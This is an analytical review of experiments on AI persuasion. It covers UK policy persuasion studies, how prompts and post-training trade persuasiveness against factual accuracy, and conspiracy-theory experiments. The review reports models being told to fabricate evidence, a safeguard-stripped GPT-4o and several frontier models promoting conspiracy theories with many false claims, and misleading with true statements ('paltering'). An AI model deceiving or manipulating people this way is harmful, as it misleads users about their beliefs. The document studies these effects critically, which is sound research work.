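| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
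| Mixed | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
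| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. To check that models followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations on their use of each strategy. On average, the strategy a prompt called for received the highest grade. No human graders confirmed this, and the researchers advise readers not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

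More persuasive prompts generally produced more claims, but the norms prompt was an exception. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive, so the number of claims alone can't explain how persuasive a prompt is. A claim that most people support a policy is checkable, but it may do less to change someone's mind than a claim about what the policy achieves.

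The information prompt also lowered the accuracy share of all four commercial models in the third experiment, by between 5 and 28 percentage points. The published tables give only a combined accuracy figure for the other seven prompts. Two of these, the mixed and debate prompts, achieved more than half of the information prompt's persuasive advantage over the basic prompt, with far fewer claims. They could offer a better compromise than either the information or the basic prompt if they also kept most of the accuracy, but that can't be determined from the combined figure.

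### Reward-model selection

Reward-model selection raised persuasion and lowered accuracy on the Llama models, and it added 1.15 claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that selection raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without selection, this Llama model had an accuracy share of 71% in the second experiment, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Because selection lowered accuracy on average, the small model with selection was probably still considerably less accurate than GPT-4o, though about equally persuasive.

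On commercial models, selection had a smaller effect on persuasion and no clear effect on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The third experiment was too small to show whether selection reduces accuracy on these models. On the Llama models, accuracy fell by about 0.96 percentage points for each point of persuasion gained (2.22 divided by 2.32). At the same rate, the third experiment's persuasion gain of 0.80 points would lower accuracy by about 0.77 percentage points. The confidence interval for the measured effect on accuracy runs from −1.08 to +0.47, so it includes both this loss and no loss.

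### Combining selection with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and added 0.42 claims per conversation, so more claims don't always mean lower accuracy. The training data may explain the improvement in accuracy. About two thirds of the persuasive conversations in the first experiment were with GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models, and fine-tuning the Llama models on such conversations could have made them argue more like GPT-4o.

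Adding the effects of the two methods gives models with both a lead of 2.58 points in persuasion and 2.67 percentage points in accuracy over models with neither. The sum is unnecessary for persuasion, because the researchers published persuasion results for all four groups.

| Llama 3.1 model | Neither method | Fine-tuning | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
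| 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

For accuracy, the tables give the average effect of each method but not the share for each group, so +2.67 is arithmetic and not a published result. Such a sum normally assumes that the methods don't interact. In a 2 × 2 design with groups of equal size, however, it is correct even if they do. Let *N*, *F*, *R* and *B* be the accuracy shares with neither method, fine-tuning, reward-model selection and both. The published effect of each method is its average effect with and without the other:

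effect of selection = ½[(*R* − *N*) + (*B* − *F*)]

effect of fine-tuning = ½[(*F* − *N*) + (*B* − *R*)]

When we add these, *R* and *F* cancel and leave *B* − *N*, the difference between using both methods and using neither. A separate analysis of the persuasion data that allows for an interaction confirms this, giving the same combined effect of 2.58 points.

The accuracy analysis left out conversations without claims, so its groups weren't exactly equal in size, but this matters little. If 70% of conversations with neither method contained a claim, compared with 81% of those with both and about 75% of the rest, even an interaction of 10 percentage points would shift the sum by only about 0.3 points. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points for the gain in accuracy.

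The researchers also gave the eight strategy prompts only to the models without fine-tuning, so part of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning could come from dropping prompts that reduce accuracy. The information prompt is the obvious candidate, but it was used in only an eighth of the conversations without fine-tuning, or about a sixth of those that contained claims. To explain the whole 4.89 points by itself, it would have had to lower accuracy by about 29 percentage points, slightly more than it did even for Grok-3. Other prompts could have contributed too.

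This weakens the conclusion that fine-tuning itself improves accuracy, but it matters less for dominance. A condition includes its prompt, and people can build a fine-tuned model with selection and no strategy prompt. On the estimated averages, that model dominates the untreated models with their mixture of prompts.

A rise of three or four percentage points in the checker's sensitivity would be enough to produce the 2.67-point gain in accuracy. A higher accuracy share also doesn't guarantee fewer false claims. If an untreated conversation contained about five claims, the average across prompts in the second experiment, about 1.2 of them would be inaccurate. With both methods, it would contain about 6.6 claims, about 1.5 of them inaccurate. A frontier based on the number of inaccurate claims would therefore probably show a small trade-off where one based on the accuracy share shows an improvement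 on both measures.

### The most persuasive conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be with the best available combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalization. Picking the condition with the highest result would overstate this maximum. If 200 conditions all had a true effect of 10 points, each estimated with a standard error of 2, the highest estimate would typically be about 15.5 by chance alone.

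To avoid this, they used cross-fitting, which keeps the data for choosing conditions separate from the data for evaluating them. It works as follows:

1. Divide the conversations into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Use the others to train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. It learns to predict attitude change from the experiment, model, post-training, prompt and personalization.
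3. Predict the attitude change for the conversations in the part set aside, then repeat the process until every conversation has a prediction.
4. Select the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measure their actual persuasive effect.

If a participant's attitude changed a lot by chance, that change can't raise the prediction for their own conversation, so it doesn't make the conversation more likely to be selected.

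The 500 selected conversations had an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations in the analysis. Among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, the effect was 26.1 points in the selected conversations and 15.2 across all conversations. The selected conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. That is about 6.8 inaccurate claims per selected conversation, compared with 0.9 overall.

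Using every method at once seems to have been little better than using a good model with the right prompt. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt had a persuasive effect of 15.5 points, made 22.3 claims per conversation and had an accuracy share of 72%. These figures include conversations with and without personalization and reward-model selection. They are so close to the results for the 500 conversations that many of those conversations may well have used this model and prompt.

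The most persuasive condition is on the observed frontier however inaccurate it is, because no other condition is as persuasive. The estimate therefore locates one end of the frontier. It can't show how much accuracy someone would gain by accepting slightly less persuasion, because accuracy played no part in how conversations were selected.

### Whether the results amount to a trade-off

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that optimizing for persuasion "may come at some cost to truthfulness". They go further in the abstract, writing that the methods that increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". For prompting, this stronger claim fits the results for the information prompt in the commercial models. For post-training, it depends on a small effect in two Llama models and on a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o that may differ in several ways.

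In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary for the association that publishes *Science*, Beckwith calls the result "a notable tradeoff" and writes that models and prompts that increased persuasion "often" reduced truthfulness. "Often" fits the data better than "systematically" because it allows for changes that improved both measures.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe a decline in accuracy among the largest and most recent models, and note that GPT-4.5 was no more accurate than the smaller Llama model. Their accuracy shares were 70% and 71% in the second experiment, but GPT-4.5's was 81% in the third. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o also scored higher in the third experiment, at 89% instead of 80%, although its persuasive effect hardly changed. Both experiments used the same issues and the same eight prompts, so these can't explain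 the difference. The checker or its search results may have changed. A shift of 9 to 11 percentage points for the same model is larger than most of the effects in the experiments, so conditions from different experiments shouldn't be compared on a single plot without an adjustment.

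## Experiments that changed truthfulness or the number of claims directly

The information prompt made models more persuasive and less accurate, which could have happened in two ways. False claims might persuade better than true ones, since a model can make invented evidence as strong as needed. Or, as AISI suggested, making more claims might persuade people even as the model runs out of reliable facts. In that case, the larger number of claims would cause both the extra persuasion and the extra errors.

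An invented example shows how the second explanation could produce a trade-off by itself. Suppose every claim, true or false, moves a listener by 0.3 points. Suppose also that the model can make ten accurate claims about the topic, and that half of any further claims it makes are false.

| Claims | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% |
| 20 | 6 | 75% |
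| 30 | 9 | 67% |

From ten claims upward, every gain in persuasion comes with a loss of accuracy, even though false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A model that could make 30 true claims would reach the same 9 points with 100% accuracy.

The plot could look much the same if false claims did have an advantage. Comparing conditions can't separate the two explanations when a prompt changes both the number of claims and their truth. Researchers have to change one while keeping the other roughly constant.

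### What the number of claims can explain

Across the eight prompts in the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between information density (the number of checkable claims the model makes in a conversation) and persuasion, although the 95% interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The researchers also predicted the number of claims in each condition from its model, prompt, post-training and personalization. This predicted number explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75% among developer-tuned models. Reward-model selection fits the same pattern, since it added claims on the Llama models, raised persuasion and slightly lowered accuracy.

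These figures don't show how adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation would affect its persuasiveness. An instruction to present evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay closer to the issue, and either could persuade people.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression to test whether inaccurate claims added to persuasion. It estimated how the average attitude change in each condition varied with the average number of claims and with the average number of inaccurate claims, in each case holding the other number fixed.

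| Conversations | One more claim, same number inaccurate (points) | One more inaccurate claim, same total (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, main round | +1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| First experiment, further round with GPT-4o | +0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

The right-hand column gives the estimated effect of replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one, and none of these estimates is positive. Adding an inaccurate claim without removing an accurate one changes both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones, so its estimated effect is the sum of the two columns. In the third experiment, that sum is about 0.01 points, compared with 0.31 for adding an accurate claim.

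Taken literally, the estimates mean that false claims had no effect on persuasion in the third experiment and reduced it in the first. The result in the first is probably due to the smallest models, which made the most errors and also argued badly in other ways. The regression is evidence against the idea that falsehoods were behind the most persuasive conditions, because that should have produced a positive estimate somewhere. But it can't show what would happen if one particular model started making more false claims, because it compares different models and prompts, even though it holds the number of claims fixed.

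### Telling a model to fabricate

In the second UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B the information prompt with an added instruction to use fabricated information, and assigned about 1,900 participants to talk with it. They compared these conversations with others in which the same model had the ordinary information prompt.

The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (0.72 to 4.29). Persuasion changed by −0.73 points (−1.74 to +0.28), a fall that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this some evidence that inaccurate claims are a byproduct of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

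The evidence is weak because the instruction changed measured accuracy so little. Nearly three quarters of the model's claims were still rated accurate. In a conversation with 20 claims, a change of 2.51 percentage points amounts to about one extra inaccurate claim in every two conversations. Either the model mostly failed to follow the instruction or the fact-checker rated many of its made-up claims as accurate.

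The experiment provides almost no information about how heavy fabrication would affect persuasion, as a rough extrapolation shows. The top of the interval for the instruction's effect is a gain of 0.28 points in persuasion. If persuasion changed in proportion to accuracy, going from entirely accurate to entirely inaccurate claims could then add about 11 points (0.28 divided by 0.0251), which is more than the whole persuasive effect of most models in the study. The same calculation at the bottom of the interval gives a loss of 69 points.

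Reward-model selection may also have slightly inflated the comparison group's persuasive effect. The published sample sizes suggest that about 800 of the group's roughly 1,770 conversations came from the main part of the experiment, where half of the conversations with this prompt used selection. Selection raised this model's persuasive effect by 2.12 points, so it could account for about 0.5 points of the 0.73-point difference. The small amount of extra fabrication probably made little difference to persuasion in either direction.

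### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change in truthfulness. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and found 91% to be false and 2% to be true.

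The outcome was the change in belief from before to after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier studies with this design had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The results are therefore close to the persuasive effect defined for the UK experiments, but they aren't the same measure.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The first used a version that researchers had further trained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. Both models were allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the standard model was required to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A search-enabled model from Perplexity rated the claims from 0 to 100, and the table counts those below 40 as false. This is a stricter test of falsehood than the cutoff of 50 in the UK experiments.

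| GPT-4o version | Model argued | Belief change toward the model's side (points) | Mean accuracy rating | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | For the theory | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Safeguards removed | Against | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard | For the theory | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard | Against | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 87.0 | 4.5% |
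| Standard, accuracy required | For the theory | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Standard, accuracy required | Against | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 89.9 | 4.0% |

Without the requirement, GPT-4o was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. But in the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

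Requiring the model to be accurate removed more than 60% of its persuasive effect when it argued for a theory, but made no detectable difference when it argued against one. Conversations in all three experiments contained about 12 or 13 checkable claims relevant to the theory, so a fall in the number of claims can't explain the loss. This is the best available evidence that truthfulness itself can limit persuasion.

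The loss had two causes. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. By these figures, weaker arguments account for around 4.3 points of the total loss of 7.4, and failures to argue for the theory account for about 3. Costello and colleagues mostly emphasize the failures, but by their own figures the weaker arguments matter at least as much.

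The result for arguments against conspiracy theories provides limited evidence because the standard model rarely made false claims when it argued against a theory. The requirement reduced the share of false claims only from 4.5% to 4.0%. The version without safeguards is a better comparison, since it made false claims nearly three times as often as the model with the requirement and was about equally persuasive.

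### Did the false claims do the persuading?

The accuracy requirement may have changed more than the truth of individual claims. A model that has to be truthful may also hedge, mention evidence on the other side or argue less forcefully, and any of these could make it less persuasive.

Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each experiment where the model promoted the theory. With the standard model, belief rose by 11.5 points in this group, compared with 11.9 points overall. This suggests that false claims did not cause most of the increase. If they had, the most accurate conversations should have been noticeably less persuasive. With the accuracy requirement, belief rose by only 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter.

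The comparison isn't decisive, because the researchers didn't assign conversations to be accurate. The most accurate conversations may mostly have been about theories with a real scandal behind them, which give a model plenty of true material. For a theory with little true evidence, the model may still have needed to invent some to be persuasive. The researchers also didn't plan this analysis before they saw the data.

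It does show that a model can promote a false theory mainly with true claims, a practice Costello and colleagues call paltering. Such claims would count as accurate, like the earlier one about security cameras.

The comparison between experiments also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited a separate sample for each experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a model with or without the accuracy requirement. The average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third, but this difference probably matters little, because age had no reliable association with how far people moved across all four experiments. The researchers didn't preregister the third experiment separately, and they label all of its results exploratory. They also hadn't preregistered the analyses of claim accuracy. Still, a drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

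### Newer models and refusals

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models at the time, with their developers' normal safeguards in place. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief in the theory (points) |
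|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

Of the three models that usually complied (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro), Claude lied least and was the most persuasive, although its lead over Grok 4 is within sampling error. Gemini's score is lower partly because it didn't promote the theory in 12% of conversations. As in the UK data, comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of lying, but there is no sign here that making twice as many false claims makes a model more persuasive.

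GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5%. Its result shows what a developer's safeguards can do, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive an accurate case for a conspiracy theory could be, because GPT-5.2 seldom made one.

Refusals also depend on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations, so a model that refuses the most extreme requests may still mislead people about less extreme subjects.

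In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. When the models promoted the theory, the largest increase for any model was 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately come to believe. Measuring persuasion by sharing instead of attitudes could therefore produce a frontier that favors accurate arguments more.

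### AI against expert human persuaders

Changing the number of claims is the other way to separate the two explanations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this, in part of its comparison between AI models and human experts. Kobi Hackenburg also led the UK experiments. In the paper's three studies of political attitudes, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions with an AI model or a human, without being told which. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the information prompt.

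In the first two studies, the models had an average persuasive effect of 13.9 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After more coaching, including practice against the AI, they reached 9.7 points.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and its replies took about a minute and a half instead of less than a second. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

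If the whole loss came from the missing claims, each claim was worth about 0.17 points, a little over half the estimate from the UK prompts. But the limit also made messages shorter and slower, which left less room to explain an argument or answer an objection. Participants' ratings suggest that information mattered most. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell furthest, by nearly 12 points on 100-point scales. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

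Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%. If true claims persuaded and false ones didn't, the count of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. Participants rarely seemed to notice inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

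The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a final average of between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 claims per conversation but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Cutting the AI's claims to a third had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the same logarithmic relationship held for the debaters, they should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the limited AI, but the confidence interval rules out a gap that large. The debaters must have persuaded people partly through other features of their conversations or by making better claims.

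### Whether the expert comparison adds points for newer models

The comparison with experts measured the persuasiveness of several models much newer than those in the UK experiments, but its main text gives no accuracy percentage for any of them. It reports only that accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human groups and others far less accurate. The details are in a supplementary figure, so the main text alone doesn't provide enough data to compare persuasion and accuracy in these models with the UK results.

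Even with accuracy shares, each model would have only one prompt for political attitudes, apart from the limited version. One point per model could show whether one model dominates another, but not how much accuracy a model loses as its prompt becomes more persuasive.

The AI models made far more claims per conversation than the human debaters did, but some models were more accurate than the humans. If those models made roughly the average number of claims for the AI models, a high information density doesn't have to mean low accuracy. This fits the idea that models lose accuracy when they run short of reliable facts, since some models would run short later than others.

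### When accuracy is costly

The experiments seem to conflict on whether falsehood makes a model more persuasive. Telling Llama to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive on UK politics, but telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The two results are compatible if accuracy reduces persuasion more when there is less true evidence for the position.

Let *P*\*(*a*) be the largest persuasive effect that any system could achieve with an accuracy share of at least *a*. Raising *a* can only rule out possible conversations, so *P*\*(*a*) never increases as *a* rises. But it can stay flat as long as the most persuasive case available is also accurate enough.

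Most policy positions have real studies, costs and examples that support them, so a model arguing for one can fill a conversation with true claims and gains little from being allowed to lie. Someone promoting a false theory will run out of supporting facts much sooner, and then has to invent evidence, mislead with true statements or concede. On this account, *P*\*(*a*) is fairly flat for many political positions until *a* gets high, but starts to fall at a much lower *a* for false factual claims. Ordinary political positions also differ in how much evidence supports them, so the amount of persuasion lost by being accurate probably varies among them too.

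The conspiracy experiments don't measure *P*\*(*a*) itself. The 4.6 points that GPT-4o achieved under the accuracy requirement include conversations in which it changed sides. A model better at selecting true but misleading claims might also lose much less persuasiveness under that requirement.

This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it. The two that changed truthfulness also differed in country, model and kind of belief. The UK instruction changed accuracy by only a few points, while the American one changed it a great deal. A proper test would randomly assign the accuracy requirement within one experiment, use positions with different amounts of true evidence behind them, and keep the number of claims constant.

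## Whether the pattern holds across topics, studies and countries

If greater accuracy reduces a model's persuasiveness more on some topics than on others, a frontier averaged over topics depends on which topics the researchers chose. The frontier may also change when researchers repeat the experiment or run it in another country. The UK experiments provide evidence on topics and repetition, and separate experiments cover elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

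### Choosing the UK issues

Hackenburg and colleagues took ten policy positions from YouGov polls for the main round of the first experiment. They wanted varied policy areas, a balance of liberal and conservative positions, and moderate initial public support, so that attitudes had room to change. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Another was that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces.

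All the later rounds used a larger set of issues from two sources. The researchers collected 611 topics from YouGov's website, and GPT-4o removed those that were irrelevant to current UK politics, too specific to the UK to make sense elsewhere, or about individual people, which left 384. The researchers also listed 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o generated six sub-topics for each area and four positions on each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative, which added 360. The researchers then reviewed all 744 by hand and removed any that were unclear, irrelevant, inappropriate or awkwardly phrased. The remaining 697, plus the original ten, make up the study's 707 issues.

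This set is much broader than those in most persuasion experiments, but it isn't a random sample of political issues. GPT-4o generated nearly half of the 744 positions and filtered the topics for the rest, so the set may favor issues that language models can write about at length. Many of the positions are also closely related, because the 360 generated ones cover only 90 sub-topics. GPT-4o removed topics about individuals, so the results don't cover arguments for or against a candidate.

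### How averaging over topics can create a trade-off

Suppose researchers test two conditions, U and V, on two topics, with equal numbers of conversations on each. The numbers are invented.

| Topic | U: persuasion, accuracy | V: persuasion, accuracy | Which condition dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 12 points, 90% | 6 points, 86% | U |
| Immigration | 7 points, 60% | 8 points, 80% | V |
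| Average | 9.5 points, 75% | 7 points, 83% | Neither |

On each topic, one condition is both more persuasive and more accurate, so there is no trade-off within a topic. A trade-off appears only in the averages, where U is more persuasive and V is more accurate. Using U for health and V for immigration would give 10 points of persuasion with 85% accuracy, which is better than either condition's average.

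The result also depends on the mix of topics, even if neither condition changes. U would dominate V overall if more than about 83% of the conversations were about health, and V would dominate U if fewer than about 14% were. The apparent trade-off exists only between those two proportions.

If one condition is better than another on both measures for every topic, it is also better on both overall averages, as long as the two conditions have the same mix of topics. But the mix behind the accuracy share may differ even when researchers assign topics at random, because that share leaves out conversations without claims. Suppose conversations are split evenly between health and immigration, and U has an accuracy share of 90% on health and 70% on immigration, while V has 88% and 68%. U makes claims in every conversation. V makes claims in every health conversation but in only a quarter of those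 about immigration, so health accounts for 80% of the conversations in its accuracy share. U's overall share is then 80% and V's is 84%. If U is also more persuasive on both topics, the plot shows a trade-off between U and V even though U is better on both measures within each topic.

This could affect the UK comparison between the information prompt, where nearly every conversation contained a claim, and the other prompts, where many didn't. The accuracy tables average over issues, so they can't show how large any effect was. Researchers could avoid the problem by calculating the accuracy share for each group of issues, then averaging those shares with the same weights in every condition.

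### Why more participants can't replace more topics

If researchers measure a persuasive effect on ten issues and want to draw conclusions about political issues in general, their estimate is uncertain because either different participants or different issues could have produced a different result.

Suppose researchers draw *K* topics at random from a very large set. They spread *N* participants in the treatment group and *N* in the control group evenly over these topics. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true persuasive effect across topics, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of participants' attitudes within a topic, after adjusting for their initial attitudes. The variance of the estimated persuasive effect is then:

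variance = *τ*²/*K* + 2*σ*²/*N*

The first term is the variance of an average over *K* topics. The second is the variance from sampling participants, and it has a factor of 2 because the treatment and control means both contain sampling error. The standard error is the square root of the sum.

Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term. With ten topics and a *τ* of 3 points, the standard error can't fall below 3/√10, or 0.95 points, however many people take part. The table shows this for a *σ* of 12 points, which is close to the value implied by the UK standard errors. The value of *τ* is an assumption.

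| Participants in each group | Standard error with 10 topics | Standard error with 697 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

With 697 topics, 1,000 people in each group give a more precise estimate than 100,000 do with ten topics.

Hackenburg and colleagues' standard analysis is a regression with HC2 standard errors, which allow some participants' answers to vary more than others' but assume that participants are independent. Two people who discuss the same issue aren't independent, because whatever is unusual about that issue affects both of them. The published standard errors therefore describe uncertainty about the average effect on the issues in the study, not on a larger set of issues they might represent.

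The topic term makes little difference in the rounds with 697 issues. If *τ* is 3, adding it raises the standard error for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 0.43 to about 0.44. Even if the related positions were equivalent to only 200 independent topics, the standard error would be about 0.48.

For the ten-issue round, the topic term could be larger than the participant term. But topics matter less when researchers compare two conditions on the same issues, because an issue on which everyone is easy to persuade raises both scores. The topic term then depends on how much the difference between the conditions varies from one issue to another. Alibaba's version of Qwen 72B was 2.4 points more persuasive than the uniformly tuned version, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 4.0. If that gap had a standard deviation of 2 points across issues, the interval would widen to roughly 0.4 to 4.4,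 which still excludes zero, but by less.

Most of the evidence that larger uniformly tuned models are both more persuasive and more accurate also comes from these ten issues. The later comparison between AI models and expert human persuaders used the same ten issues, all UK policy positions, in its studies of political attitudes. Participants in the conspiracy experiments each named their own theory, so those results cover many conspiracy theories but no other kind of topic.

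### The same models in two UK experiments

The third UK experiment partly repeats the second. Both used the same 697 issues and eight prompts, and both included GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. As before, "other" means the average over the seven prompts besides the information prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy share, second experiment | Accuracy share, third experiment | Persuasive effect, second (points) | Persuasive effect, third (points) |
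|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other | 82.0% | 89.5% | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Information | 73.3% | 84.4% | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 70.5% | 82.0% | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 55.7% | 72.2% | 14.7 | 15.5 |

None of the four changes in persuasion is larger than 0.8 points, and all are well within sampling error. Accuracy rose by 7.5 to 16.4 percentage points, and each increase is at least six times its standard error, so these increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

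On each measure, the four conditions ranked in the same order in both experiments. The more persuasive a condition was, the less accurate it was, so all four are on the observed frontier if we consider only these conditions. This is good evidence that the pattern wasn't a fluke of one sample, although two of the conditions were almost tied on persuasion in the third experiment.

The size of the apparent trade-off was much less stable. In the second experiment, the information prompt made GPT-4.5 3.7 points more persuasive and lowered its accuracy share by 14.7 percentage points, a loss of about 4 percentage points of accuracy for each point of persuasion. In the third, the prompt made it 5.0 points more persuasive and lowered its accuracy share by 9.9 percentage points, a loss of about 2 for each point. For GPT-4o, the loss per point fell from about 5 to about 3. These ratios are imprecise,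 especially in the smaller second experiment, but anyone using the frontier to estimate how much a more persuasive prompt would reduce accuracy could get quite different answers from the two experiments.

Putting both experiments on one plot would be misleading, because each of the four conditions from the second experiment would appear less persuasive and less accurate than some condition from the third. For three of them, that condition would be the same model with the same prompt. The fourth, GPT-4.5 with other prompts, would appear less persuasive and less accurate than GPT-4.5 with the information prompt in the third experiment. A reader could conclude that the information prompt does not reduce accuracy, even though each experiment separately found a large drop.

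### What could have changed between the experiments

The share of inaccurate claims fell by between 37% and 42% in each of the four conditions, so whatever caused the change seems to have affected both models and both groups of prompts similarly.

One possibility is that the fact-checking changed. The search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the claims between 1 April and 18 May 2025, so it may have rated the two sets of claims weeks apart. OpenAI could have updated the model in that time, and its searches could have returned different pages. If the checker became more likely to accept claims of every kind, the share rated accurate would rise and the gaps between conditions could shrink, as the error formula for fact-checkers implies.

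The claims themselves may also have become more accurate, perhaps because OpenAI altered GPT-4.5 between the experiments. This is less plausible for GPT-4o, because the researchers identify the version they used by its date. The two experiments also recruited participants separately, so participants may have asked different questions or raised different objections, though the number of claims per conversation hardly changed.

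Two differences in procedure explain little of the rise in accuracy. Reward-model selection used 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, but accuracy rose about as much without selection. Conversations without claims can't explain the rise with the information prompt either, because both experiments had almost none. The published results don't distinguish between the remaining explanations.

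Changes aren't always so uniform. The first and second experiments both tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B with the same eight prompts. On the ten issues in the first experiment's main round, GPT-4o had an accuracy share of 85.3% and Llama had 73.7%. On the second experiment's 697 issues, GPT-4o's share fell to 79.7% while Llama's rose to 77.1%. The gap between them shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 2.6, far more than chance would produce.

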